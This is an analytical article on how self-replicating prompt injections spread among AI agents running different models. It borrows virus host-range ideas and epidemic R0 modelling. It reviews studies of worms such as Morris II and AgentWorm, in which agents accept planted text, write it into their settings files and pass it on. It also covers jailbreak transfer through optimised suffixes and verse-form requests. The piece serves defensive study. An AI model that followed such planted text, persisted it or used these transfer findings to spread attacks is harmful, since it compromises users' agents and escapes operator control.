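# How far self-replicating prompts can spread between different AI models

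## Prompt replicators, host models and host range

A prompt replicator is text that leads an AI agent to act on it and to pass it, or a working variant, to other agents. Like a virus, it cannot copy itself. It relies on the language model inside each agent it reaches, called its host model, and it stops spreading where that model does not follow the text. The replicator's host range is the set of host models on which it completes its whole cycle, from arrival in one agent to transmission to the next. Biologists use the same term for the hosts a virus can infect. The comparison raises the question of whether a replicator runs out of hosts if agents run many different models and developers keep replacing them with new versions.

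### Agents and their context

A large language model generates text one fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on all the text before it. An AI agent is a program that connects such a model to tools. When the model's output calls for a tool (a web search, an email, a command to the operating system), the program carries out the action, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, as four parts: the model, a layer that runs the tools, a set of files holding procedures and memories, and a file that sets the agent's personality and limits. The software loads its main instruction files at the start of every session, so a line that someone adds to them also affects later sessions.

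Everything a model works from at a given moment is in its context window, a single stretch of text that includes the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever set up the agent), the user's request, the emails and web pages the agent fetches, and messages from other agents. Zhang and colleagues point out that all of this text influences what the model generates next, whatever its source. Software can mark the boundaries, but the model still has to infer which parts are instructions, and it appears to rely heavily on style to do so. Willison (2026) quoted researchers who stripped the style from attack texts while keeping their meaning, which cut average attack success from 61% to 10%. Models from different developers may well respond to different cues, which would be one reason a replicator works on some models and fails on others.

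### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak gets a model to break its own rules, for example by answering a request that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions that an attacker has planted in data, such as a web page that an agent is summarising. Willison (2024), who coined the term prompt injection, insists that the two "are not the same thing". His definitions, reproduced in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, say that a prompt injection requires an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt, whereas a jailbreak targets the safety filters within the model. However, according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, two widely used catalogues of security threats, both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

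Willison's distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking also matters for replicators. A replicator normally reaches an agent as a prompt injection, and the behaviour it calls for can look harmless, such as saving a few lines to a settings file or including a paragraph in a reply. Zhang and colleagues call the acceptance they observed "not a conventional jailbreak", because the model reasoned that it was making a legitimate configuration change. A model that resists every known jailbreak could therefore still pass on a replicator. Jailbreak results are only indirect evidence about host range, and they can also overstate it, since a model that yields to a jailbreak may fail to copy a replicator.

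### One cycle, and where it breaks

Morris II is a simple example of the cycle. Its makers presented it in 2024 as the first worm (self-spreading malicious software) aimed at generative AI applications, and Schneier (2024) reprinted their account in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*. An email assistant receives an email containing the replicator and files it in a database that it searches when drafting replies. When a user's query later brings that email into the context window, the model follows the text and copies it into a reply. The reply goes to another person, whose assistant files it in turn. The makers distinguish replication (the model repeats the text in its output), payload (the harmful act, here spam or the theft of personal data) and propagation (delivery to new agents). The carrier here is an email, but it can also be a web page, a document, an image or an installable skill (a package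 that gives an agent a new ability).

Each step can fail. The text may never enter the context window, because a filter removes the email or the database search does not retrieve it. If it does enter, it may have no effect because the model treats it as material to summarise. A model that follows the text may still not store it, or the software may block the action. A replicator that is neither stored nor sent disappears when the session ends. The outgoing copy may lack a sentence that the next model needs, or go to someone who does not run an agent.

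In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) sent replicating text through chains of cooperating agents and sorted the failures by cause. When the attack failed with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model had ignored the text in 66% of cases. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo the figure was 9%, and a larger share of failures came from incomplete copies, errors or agents that did nothing. GPT-4o was thus better at ignoring the attack, but also better at reproducing the text once it had accepted it. Safety training and general competence can have opposite effects on a model's suitability as a host.

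Zhang and colleagues count an agent as infected only if the text persists in its settings file, the payload runs at the next start and the agent sends the text to others. On Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant of the five models they tested, the text persisted in 65% of trials, the payload ran in 48% and the agent passed the text on in 55%. All three happened in 40%. Some agents therefore passed the text on without running its payload, so a defence that blocks only the payload does not fully stop the spread.

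Losses at each stage of replication multiply. Suppose a model accepts 80% of the replicators that enter its context window, 80% of those are stored, and 80% of the stored copies lead to a usable outgoing copy. The whole cycle then succeeds in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of cases. A jailbreak test counts a success as soon as one forbidden answer appears, so it measures only something like the acceptance rate, and a successful jailbreak is a weaker finding than a successful infection.

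### Host range in virology

Virologists face the same difficulty with bacteriophages, or phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Hyman (2025), in *Are You My Host?*, divides host range by how far an infection gets. The adsorptive host range is the set of bacteria a phage can bind to, and the penetrative range is the set it can insert its genome into. The bactericidal range is the set it can kill, whether or not new phages result, and the productive range is the set that yields new phages. The penetrative range is wider than the productive range because many bacteria have defences that act after the genome enters. Stanchek and Hyman (2026), in *Putting Evolution to Work*, mainly use "host range" to mean the productive range, and by their definition a bacterium is outside the host range if any step of infection fails.

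The stages carry over to agents as follows.

| Stage | Phage | Prompt replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Binds to the cell | Enters the context window |
| Entry | Inserts its genome | The model follows it as an instruction |
| Production | New phages form inside the cell | The agent stores it or acts on it, and writes a working copy |
| Release | New phages leave the cell | The agent sends the copy where another agent will read it |

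The analogy with phages is weakest at the point of contact, because a phage's ability to bind depends on the cell's surface, while the agent's software mostly determines whether a text enters the context window and the model has very little effect.

A virus can infect many more kinds of host than it can keep spreading in, as an experiment with nematode worms shows. Shaw and Kennedy (2022), in *Developing an empirical model for spillover and emergence*, exposed 84 wild strains to Orsay virus, a gut virus of one nematode species, and found that 21 could be infected. They then exposed fresh populations of those 21 strains and moved 20 adults from each to a clean plate, repeating the transfer up to five times. They found no transmission in 10 strains. In 5 the virus died out during the transfers, and in 6 it lasted to the end in at least one replicate. An infection test alone would have counted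 all 21 strains as hosts, more than three times the number that sustained transmission. Shaw and Kennedy note that most host-range studies do not separate these outcomes.

*Vector‐borne diseases‐knowledge maps* uses the term dead-end host for a species that becomes infected but does not contribute to onward transmission. *Onward transmission of viruses* (Wasik, de Wit and colleagues, 2019) reserves "true host ranges" for species that are naturally infected and can sustain transmission. Similarly, a model that follows a replicator's payload but never passes the text on is a dead-end host and lies outside the host range. A model inside the range does pass the text on, but whether an outbreak continues depends on the reproduction number, which is the average number of new infections that one infected agent causes in an otherwise uninfected population.

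### Specialists, generalists and nested ranges

A specialist replicator works on one or a few host models, and a generalist works on many. Among viruses, *A genome-wide association study identifies Arabidopsis thaliana genes* gives mumps virus as a specialist and cucumber mosaic virus, which infects more than 1,000 plant species, as a generalist. Hyman warns that no standard defines a "narrow" or "broad" host range, so the terms make sense only when comparing phages tested on the same panel of hosts. *Understanding Bacteriophage Specificity in Natural Microbial Communities* describes phages that infect bacteria from several genera but fail on some strains within a genus. By the same reasoning, a prompt that works on one model from each of five developers would not necessarily work on every model those developers sell.

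The pattern of infection across many attackers and hosts matters as much as how many hosts any one attacker can infect. In a nested pattern, the narrower host ranges are subsets of the broader ones, so attackers that infect the most resistant hosts also infect the less resistant ones. *Genomic analysis of Ostreococcus tauri-infecting viruses reveals a hypervariable region* describes this pattern in the viruses of a marine alga, where the narrowest specialists infect only the most susceptible strain. In a modular pattern, groups of attackers specialise on separate groups of hosts. *Resolving the structure of phage–bacteria interactions in the context of natural diversity* reports a sparse and modular pattern among 248 phages and 279 bacterial hosts. Some networks combine the two patterns. *Multi-species host range of staphylococcal phages isolated from wastewater* reports a moderately nested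 and moderately modular network in which 1,135 of 11,562 pairings led to infection.

Diversity among models would limit spread much more if host ranges are modular than if they are nested. In the modular case, a replicator that spreads among agents running one group of models does not spread beyond that group. In the nested case, a replicator that works on the most resistant model also works on all the others, so mixing models does little to stop it.

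### Four differences between two agents

Two agents can run models from different families. A family is a group of models from one developer that share a base model or training recipe, such as Llama, Qwen or Claude. The models can also differ in size (the number of values adjusted during training), or be different versions released months apart under nearly the same name. The surrounding software can differ too, including the system prompt, tools and permissions.

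Experiments rarely vary these factors one at a time. Jailbreak tests on bare models, without agent software, mostly provide evidence about family and size. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, which are similar in size but come from different developers. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran two sizes of Llama 2 under 49 different generation settings. Lee and Tiwari compared GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 Turbo, two versions from the same developer that also differ in capability. Zhang and colleagues tested five models from different developers with the same OpenClaw software, and in a separate experiment they carried the attack over to another agent program, Hermes Agent. Researchers can isolate the effect of an update only by running the same attack on successive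 versions of one model with the software unchanged.

A monoculture is a population whose members are so alike that one attack works on nearly all of them. Which similarities matter depends on the attack. Ten products from ten companies may form a monoculture if they all call the same model, and agents running on quite different models may form one for a generalist replicator. When all the agents in a population run on the same model, even a narrow specialist can reach almost all of them.

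### Attack success rate and transfer rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attack's stated goal on a given model. The transfer rate is the attack success rate on a model for which the attack was not developed. Chouldechova and colleagues write L₀ for the system on which an attacker builds an attack and L for the system under test. The attack is direct if the two are the same and a transfer attack if they differ. They also point out that published rates usually count goals instead of attempts, so a study reports the fraction of forbidden requests on a list for which the attack worked, often on the best of several tries.

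The choice of test requests can inflate a measured transfer rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier study that used 160 supposedly harmful requests. Models had complied with between 31% and 52% of them without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one of the ten requests in the political activities category a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A high transfer rate on such a list partly reflects requests that no model had much reason to refuse.

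The number of tries has an even larger effect. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 60% in 90 tries, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate, and about 98% in 392. The figure of 392 tries comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized. One method scored 89% and its rival 31% on the same model, but the first could choose from 392 responses per request, while the second had only one. Repetition can produce harmful answers even without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered harmful requests 100 times, and their stricter judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

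The judge decides whether a response counts as a success, and can be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases scored the attack at 96.0% across three models. A language model scored it at 2.7%, based on how specific and convincing the answers were. Of the 50 Vicuna responses that Nguyen and colleagues read, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

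Judges can also err more on one model than on another, which is a particular danger for transfer rates. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The expected measured rate is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the models. A reader could easily mistake that gap for a partial failure to transfer.

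Replicator experiments can use firmer checks. Zhang and colleagues looked for the text in the agent's settings file, for a marker file that the payload leaves on disk, and for the text in the agent's next message. The results still depended on the number of tries. Allowing up to three attempts per target raised full success on DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78% but on GLM-5 only from 48% to 56%, widening the gap between the two models from 6 points to 22. Outside the laboratory, K is the number of times an agent encounters the replicator. If encounters were independent, a model that accepts the replicator 10% of the time would have an 88% chance of accepting it at least once in 20 encounters. They are unlikely to be fully independent, since a model that rejects a text for a stable reason will tend to keep rejecting it. But a model that looks safe in a single-try test may still fall within the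 host range of a replicator it encounters every day.

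## How transfer rates decide whether a replicator can spread

A transfer rate describes a single encounter between a replicator and an agent. Whether the replicator spreads also depends on how many agents an infected one reaches, which models they run and how long the infection lasts. Epidemiologists combine these quantities in the reproduction number, R0, and have a standard way to calculate it for populations with different kinds of hosts.

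### The next-generation matrix

Diekmann et al. (1990) define R0 as the number of new cases that a typical infected individual causes over its whole infectious period. If all hosts are alike, every infected individual is typical and R0 is a simple product. If they differ, agents on one model may infect many others while agents on another infect few. *Mathematical epidemiology*, a review of the field, explains that modellers cannot calculate R0 for such a population by following a single case and have to track the new infections in each group separately.

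They do this with a next-generation matrix, for which Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts (2010), in *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models*, give a recipe. As *Complex responses to movement-based disease control* puts it in a study of livestock trading, the entry K_ij is the expected number of new cases of type i that arise from one case of type j. For agents, the type is the host model. Let k be the number of contacts an agent makes per cycle, f_i the share of agents that run model i, and p_ij the chance that an infected agent on model j infects a clean agent on model i when they meet. Let γ be the chance that operators clean an infected agent at the end of a cycle, so that an infection lasts 1/γ cycles on average. Then

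K_ij = k × f_i × p_ij / γ.

R0 is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix. It is the factor by which infections multiply each generation once the share of infections on each model stops changing. Suppose that half of all agents run model A and half run model B, that k is 5, and that operators clean every infection after one cycle. The replicator succeeds in 30% of contacts between agents on the same model, in 80% of contacts from A to B, and in 5% from B to A. One infected A agent then causes 0.75 new infections on A and 2 on B, while one infected B agent causes 0.125 on A and 0.75 on B. If the outbreak starts with one A agent, the next four generations contain 2.75, 3.81, 4.86 and 6.10 infections. The growth factor falls from 2.75 to 1.39, 1.27 and then 1.25, where it stays. Estimating R0 from the first agent alone would give 2.75, more than twice the true value of 1.25, because A agents spread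 the replicator well but soon make up only a fifth of those infected.

Van den Driessche and Watmough note that invasion is always possible if R0 is above 1, whereas every chain of infections eventually ends if it is below 1. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) apply the same matrix to agents that pick up unsafe behaviour from one another. They stress that R0 has to come from measurements of a deployed system, including its contact and cleaning rates, but they did not make those measurements. Their experiment comes close to filling one column of p_ij. A single Qwen model wrote unfinished harmful work, and four models that inherited it carried out the harmful step in 40% to 95% of cases. They did not test whether those four models would pass anything on.

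### How common a specialist's host must be

A specialist that works on only one model leaves a single nonzero entry in the matrix, so R0 is k × f × p / γ. It can spread only if its host model's share of agents exceeds

γ / (k × p).

Zhang and colleagues assumed five contacts per cycle and measured an infection chance of 0.84 on Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant model they tested. With these values, the host model's share must reach 24% for the replicator to spread if operators clean every infection after one cycle, 12% if they clean half of the infections each cycle, and 1.2% if they clean 5%. The table also gives the infection rate for Minimax-M2.5 when the replicator has only one attempt per target (0.62), and the rates for the more resistant Kimi-K2.5 with up to three attempts (0.40) and with one (0.22).

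| Infection chance per contact | Share needed, γ = 1 | Share needed, γ = 0.5 | Share needed, γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 24% | 12% | 1.2% |
| 0.62 | 32% | 16% | 1.6% |
| 0.40 | 50% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 0.22 | 91% | 45% | 4.5% |

The cleaning rate changes the threshold more than the choice of model does. The number of contacts matters as much as the cleaning rate, and the assumed five per cycle may be too many. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of 30 people whose personal assistants read and write shared files, with every assistant in a group running the same model. Assistants infected early in a run infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. In a population running one model, R0 equals k × p / γ, so a specialist's threshold share is 1/R0. The threshold would be 76% for GPT-5.6 Luna, whose early reproduction number was 1.32, and 47% for Kimi-K2.6, whose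 number was 2.12. These estimates are rough because they rest on 19 to 30 early infections per model, and a single agent that infected 19 others raised Kimi's reproduction number.

The low numbers were due more to limited exposure than to resistance. In a set of smaller groups, assistants that read an infected file adopted its goal in 69% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, but only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected. A specialist could need a very common host simply because agents seldom encounter infected material.

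### Cleaning, and what it leaves behind

Agents seem to remove few replicators themselves. In all 90 of Zhang and colleagues' persistence trials, the replicator was still in the agent's settings file after five restarts. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports no measurable loss from memory over 15 time steps. γ therefore depends on operators and their software, and neither study measured how often operators intervene.

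When cleaning is fast, the result depends on whether operators can clean an agent before it contacts others. The formula for K_ij assumes that an agent makes one cycle's contacts before anyone can clean it. Zhang and colleagues convert their rates to continuous time, which in effect lets operators clean some agents before they have passed anything on. The replicator then spreads only if k × p exceeds γ / (1 − γ), rather than γ. With one contact per cycle, an infection chance of 63% and a cleaning chance of 50%, their projected outbreak dies out, even though k × p / γ gives an R0 of 1.26. At a cleaning chance of 5%, the two thresholds are almost the same.

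Slow cleaning helps a replicator only if an infected agent keeps meeting new agents. Wu and colleagues list repeated contacts among the things that shift the threshold. If an agent has the same five contacts in every cycle, and one of them infected it, it can infect at most four others, however long it stays infected. With p at 0.84 and a cleaning chance of 5%, it will infect 99% of those that run the host model before anyone cleans it. Leaving reinfection aside, R0 is then about four times the host model's share, so the threshold is about 25%, compared with 1.2% when the contacts are new each cycle. The lowest thresholds in the table therefore apply to agents that keep meeting new agents, for example on a public forum, and not to a small team whose assistants exchange files only with each other.

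A cleaned agent can also catch the replicator again. Zhang and colleagues projected infections among 40,000 agents, assuming that cleaned agents are as vulnerable as before. When an infected agent had a 5% chance of being cleaned each cycle, the infected share levelled off at 95% to 97%. With a 50% chance, it levelled off at 37% to 58%. To end such an outbreak by cleaning alone, operators would have to push R0 below 1. Changing the host model or blocking the carrier could have a more lasting effect, because either would make reinfection less likely.

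An infected carrier can also outlast the infected agent. In one run of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single file infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps. In another, the first assistant to read an infected file did not adopt the file's goal, but three later readers did. Those three and the assistants infected downstream of them accounted for 25 of the run's 28 infections. Operators might clean an agent immediately after it writes two infected files. If each file still infects one clean reader before someone deletes it, the agent has caused two new infections. A value of γ based only on agents would not account for these later infections.

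### How much transfer is enough

A replicator that sometimes works on other models needs a less common host. Take five model families with equal shares, five contacts per cycle, and cleaning after one cycle. An infected agent then meets one agent from each family per cycle, on average. If the replicator infects 84% of the agents it meets in one family and a share t of those in the other four, then

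R0 = 0.84 + 4t.

Without transfer the replicator dies out, but a transfer rate above 4% sustains it. An attack with a 5% transfer rate would look like a near-total failure in a jailbreak study, but here it would be enough for the replicator to spread. The 4% threshold applies only when cleaning is this fast. If operators clean half of the infections each cycle, R0 is 1.68 + 8t, and the replicator spreads even without transfer.

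Adding families raises the transfer rate a replicator needs, but only up to a point. For n equal families,

R0 = (k / γ) × (p + (n − 1) × t) / n.

With ten families the required transfer rate is 13%, and with twenty it is 17%. It never exceeds γ / k, which is 20% here, because with very many families almost every contact is with an agent from another family. With a cleaning chance of 5%, this limit falls to 1%.

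Below the threshold, a replicator can still infect quite a few agents before it dies out. Wu and colleagues give a formula for the expected number of infected agents, including the first. In the example with five equal families, it reduces to 1 / (1 − R0). The average chain contains about 6 agents with no transfer and 25 with a 3% transfer rate, so a replicator that cannot sustain itself could still badly affect a small population.

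Transfer between two models raises R0 only if it works in both directions, so calculating R0 requires both rates. In the example with models A and B, the replicator infected 80% of B agents when it came from A, but only 5% of A agents when it came from B. If that 5% were zero, R0 would fall from 1.25 to 0.75, even with transfer from A to B unchanged. The replicator would still spill over to B but would not return to A, like an animal virus in a dead-end host.

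The formula 0.84 + 4t gives R0 for two kinds of replicator. The first is a fixed text written for one model family, which succeeds at the same rate on a given model whichever agent sends it. At a transfer rate of 4%, 84% of its infections occur in that family. The second is a text that each agent rewrites, provided the new version works best on the agent's own family. Its infections divide equally among the five families. If all the agents in the family the fixed text was written for switched to the other four, the fixed text's R0 would fall from 1 to 0.2. The rewritten text's R0 would rise from 1 to 1.2, because each agent would share a family with more of the others.

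### Agents that mostly meet their own kind

These calculations all assume that agents meet at random, so a model's share of contacts equals its share of agents. That would not hold if, for example, a company's assistants all ran on one model and mostly exchanged messages with each other. *The Computation of R0 for Discrete-Time Epidemic Models with Dynamic Heterogeneity* (de Jong, Diekmann and Heesterbeek) allows for any contact intensity between types. For agents, this means replacing f_i with the share of model j's contacts that are with agents running model i.

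A specialist whose host model runs 20% of agents, with k = 5, p = 0.84 and cleaning after one cycle, has an R0 of 0.84 under random contact, so it dies out. If agents instead make half of their contacts within their own model's group and half at random, R0 rises to 2.52. This is because a fifth of the random contacts also reach the same model, so 60% of a host agent's contacts are with agents that use its model. Restricting only 5% of contacts to the agent's own group would bring R0 to 1.

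Even a model run by only 1% of agents can then sustain an outbreak. With the same half-and-half pattern, R0 is 2.12, although the outbreak cannot grow beyond that 1%. For the five equal families, the pattern changes R0 from 0.84 + 4t to 2.52 + 2t. The replicator can now survive without transfer, but it cannot leave its first family without it. In a strongly clustered population, diversity is therefore more likely to limit the size of an outbreak than to prevent one.

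Another kind of clustering reduces spread. If an agent's contacts are also in contact with each other, several infected agents may reach the same target, and only one of them can infect it. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, people who shared files with the same person were about twice as likely to share files with each other as they would be in a random network of the same size. A calculation that assumes each contact is new and unconnected to the others overstates spread in such groups.

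### Whether mixing models always helps

Replacing half of a vulnerable population with agents on a resistant model reduces spread, but replacing all of it would too, so the reduction doesn't show that diversity itself helps. Testing that requires comparing a mixed population with a uniform one that has the same average susceptibility. The result of that comparison depends on how p_ij varies.

If success depends only on the recipient, mixing has no effect on R0. Write s_i for the chance that an agent on model i catches the replicator from any infected agent. The matrix then gives

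R0 = (k / γ) × the average of s_i over all agents.

With k = 5 and cleaning after one cycle, a population in which every agent has a 42% chance of infection has the same R0, 2.1, as one in which half the agents have an 84% chance and the rest are immune. But the outbreak infects fewer agents in the mixed population. If no agent can be infected twice, the standard epidemic formula predicts that 82% of the uniform population eventually becomes infected, compared with 41% of the mixed one. This is because 82% of the susceptible half becomes infected and none of the immune half does.

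The same arithmetic applies within a single model. A success rate of 42%, averaged over many trials, could mean that every agent accepts the replicator 42% of the time, or that 42% of agents always accept it and the others never do, perhaps because their system prompts differ. Both give the same R0 if contacts are always new. But retrying an agent after a failed attempt can work only in the first case, and in the second the outbreak cannot reach more than 42% of agents.

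Mixing can even raise R0, if the models that most readily catch a replicator are also the ones that most readily pass it on. Suppose that every agent in a uniform population accepts the replicator in 40% of contacts and, once infected, produces a working copy 40% of the time. With five contacts, R0 is 5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the replicator dies out. Now let half the agents run a model with 70% for both rates and half a model with 10% for both. The averages are still 40%, but R0 is 5 × (0.49 + 0.01) / 2 = 1.25. Seven out of eight infections fall on the more susceptible model, so the typical infected agent transmits far better than the average agent does. In general, if s_i is the chance of accepting and τ_i the chance of passing on a working copy,

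R0 = (k / γ) × (mean of s × mean of τ + covariance of s and τ).

The covariance is positive when the two rates tend to be high in the same models. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. In Lee and Tiwari's experiments, GPT-4o was harder to infect than GPT-3.5 Turbo but better at copying, which suggests a negative covariance. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B adopted the goal more often than the other two models and reproduced it about twice as often in the files they wrote. With those rates, an even mix of the four models would have an R0 only about 5% higher than a uniform population with the same averages. This estimate is rough because each model faced an attack text optimised for it, but it suggests that the effect is real and fairly small.

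For a given average within-model susceptibility, a mix of models lowers R0 only when a replicator works better on some models than on others and no single text or variant works well on all of them. The reduction comes from low transfer rates between models rather than from the number of models.

### Uneven spread and changing text

R0 is an average, so it doesn't show when a few agents do most of the spreading. In the large groups in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53% of infected assistants infected no one, while the 20% that spread it most caused 69% of transmissions. The three assistants that infected the most others were each the most widely read in their run. A specialist might therefore survive on a rare model if that model ran the best-connected agents.

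Uneven spread also makes it more likely that a replicator with an R0 above 1 dies out by chance. Pooled over all models, the early reproduction number was 1.66. If every infected agent were equally likely to pass the replicator on, a single introduction would die out about 33% of the time. With the unevenness that *Share-Borne AI Virus* estimated, it would die out about 64% of the time. That is probably too high, because the estimate of unevenness includes assistants infected late, when few clean ones remained. All 12 runs, each started with three infected files, produced outbreaks.

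The calculations also treat p_ij as constant from one generation to the next, which is realistic only if the text stays the same. Zhang and colleagues' replicator succeeded in 96% of hops when it travelled as an installable skill, but in 74% when agents had to write out the text themselves, and the wording became weaker and vaguer along the chain. *Share-Borne AI Virus* mainly tested an attack in which the attacker's server restored the text at each step. Without the server, agents that held the text in memory left it out of 32% of the files they wrote at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third.

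If the success rate fell by a fifth with every generation, a replicator that started with an R0 of 4.2 would drop below 1 in the eighth generation. Starting from one agent, it would infect about 700 before then and about 1,100 in all, but it would not become established. Rewriting could also help the replicator spread, if an altered copy succeeded on a model where the original had failed. Transfer rates would have to be measured separately for each such variant, because rates measured on the original text would understate how far it could spread.

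## How often attacks written for one model work on another

In a population of five equally common model families, with fast cleaning, a transfer rate just above 4% is enough to keep a replicator spreading. Most measured transfer rates come from ordinary attacks, which do not copy themselves, and they range from 0% to nearly 100%. These rates correspond roughly to only the acceptance step of a replicator's cycle. The type of attack also matters, because the models most vulnerable to jailbreaks can be the least vulnerable to prompt injections.

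### Optimised suffixes

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) published what they believed were the first automatically generated jailbreaks to transfer reliably across many models. Their program searched for a suffix, a near-gibberish string added after a forbidden request that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The search needs access to a model's internal calculations, so they ran it on open models, which anyone can download. They ran it twice on two sizes of Vicuna, using 25 harmful requests, and a third time on the same models plus two sizes of Guanaco. They then tested the suffixes on 388 other requests and on five commercial models not used in the search. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each attack worked.

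| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined into one text | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of these four texts works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

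The last row is the highest because it allows four tries per request. For PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues also checked eight answers to each prompt, for up to 32 tries per request. The average rate across the five models is 50% with all four texts, 30% with the single suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco, and 21% with the better Vicuna suffix.

A replicator normally travels as one text, so the joined suffix represents it better than the last row does. Joining suffixes that each work on a few models does not necessarily produce a text that works on many. It raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47% to 80%, but lowered it on GPT-4 and more than halved it on PaLM 2. GPT-4 often failed to interpret the longer text and responded with a request for clarification.

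A longer search could also make an attack less effective on other models. In the run on all four open models, success on commercial models rose during the first half and then began to fall, even though the suffix was still improving slightly on the open models.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade and colleagues (2024) found that such suffixes transferred inconsistently among 13 open models. The target's training made a large difference. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with a suffix optimised directly on them, while models trained to imitate example answers were less robust.

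Zou and colleagues showed that one suffix can work on many requests and on several models that the search never used. Meade and colleagues found that this does not happen dependably, which is compatible with the first finding. Zou and colleagues' 2023 results were already uneven, since the Vicuna suffixes worked on about a third of requests to GPT-4 and on none to Claude 2. They suggest that the higher rates on OpenAI's models may come from Vicuna's training on ChatGPT outputs. Angell and colleagues later tested what predicts transfer.

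The two papers seem to disagree about direct attacks. Zou and colleagues reached an 84% success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat with a suffix optimised on that model. Meta had trained the model on human preferences, and Meade and colleagues found that this kind of training gave strong protection.

### Harmful requests in verse

Readable attacks do not need a source model, because people or language models can write them in ordinary language. For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each containing a harmful request, and sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine developers. They did not write the poems for any particular model, so all 25 results count as transfer rates. On average, the models complied with 62% of the poems. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with all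 20 and GPT-5 nano with none.

Bisconti and colleagues then had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety test as verse. Across the 25 models, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% for the original prose to 43% for the verse. The increase varied greatly between developers.

| Developer | Harmful answers to prose | Harmful answers to verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% |
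| Mistral AI | 22% | 71% |
| Google | 9% | 66% |
| Qwen | 6% | 62% |
| Moonshot AI | 6% | 52% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% |
| xAI | 12% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 9% |
| Anthropic | 2% | 5% |

Attacks written in verse transfer far more widely than the 2023 suffixes did, but "universal" is too strong a word. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers less often to verse (0.6%) than to prose (2.3%).

The choice of poems also made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 45% of the handwritten poems but only 10% of the converted requests. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b complied with 50% and 9%, respectively. The underlying requests also differed, so not all of the gap comes from the writing. Testing only the 20 handwritten poems would have made both models look about five times as vulnerable as testing only the converted requests.

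Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. All three were also among the 25 targets, and one, DeepSeek-R1, had written the verse. The judges counted willing engagement with a harmful request as a success, so an answer could count without containing usable instructions. People checked 600 of the answers and largely agreed with the judges. Bisconti and colleagues consider their rates a likely lower bound, although they also cite evidence that such judges overcount harmful answers. The rise from prose to verse is more reliable than the absolute rates because the same judges scored both, but the verse may have misled the judges too.

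### Injection attacks on agents

The AI security company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute have run large public competitions in which participants try to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the one held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules at least once in every scenario.

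The competition allowed direct and indirect attacks. In a direct attack, the attacker is the agent's user, much as in a jailbreak. An indirect attack is a prompt injection. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of user sessions and indirect attacks in 27.1%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, such as misusing a tool, where the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. A replicator usually arrives in data, so the indirect rates are more relevant to it. These rates are per session, so they can't be compared with the overall success rate of 3.4% per attempt.

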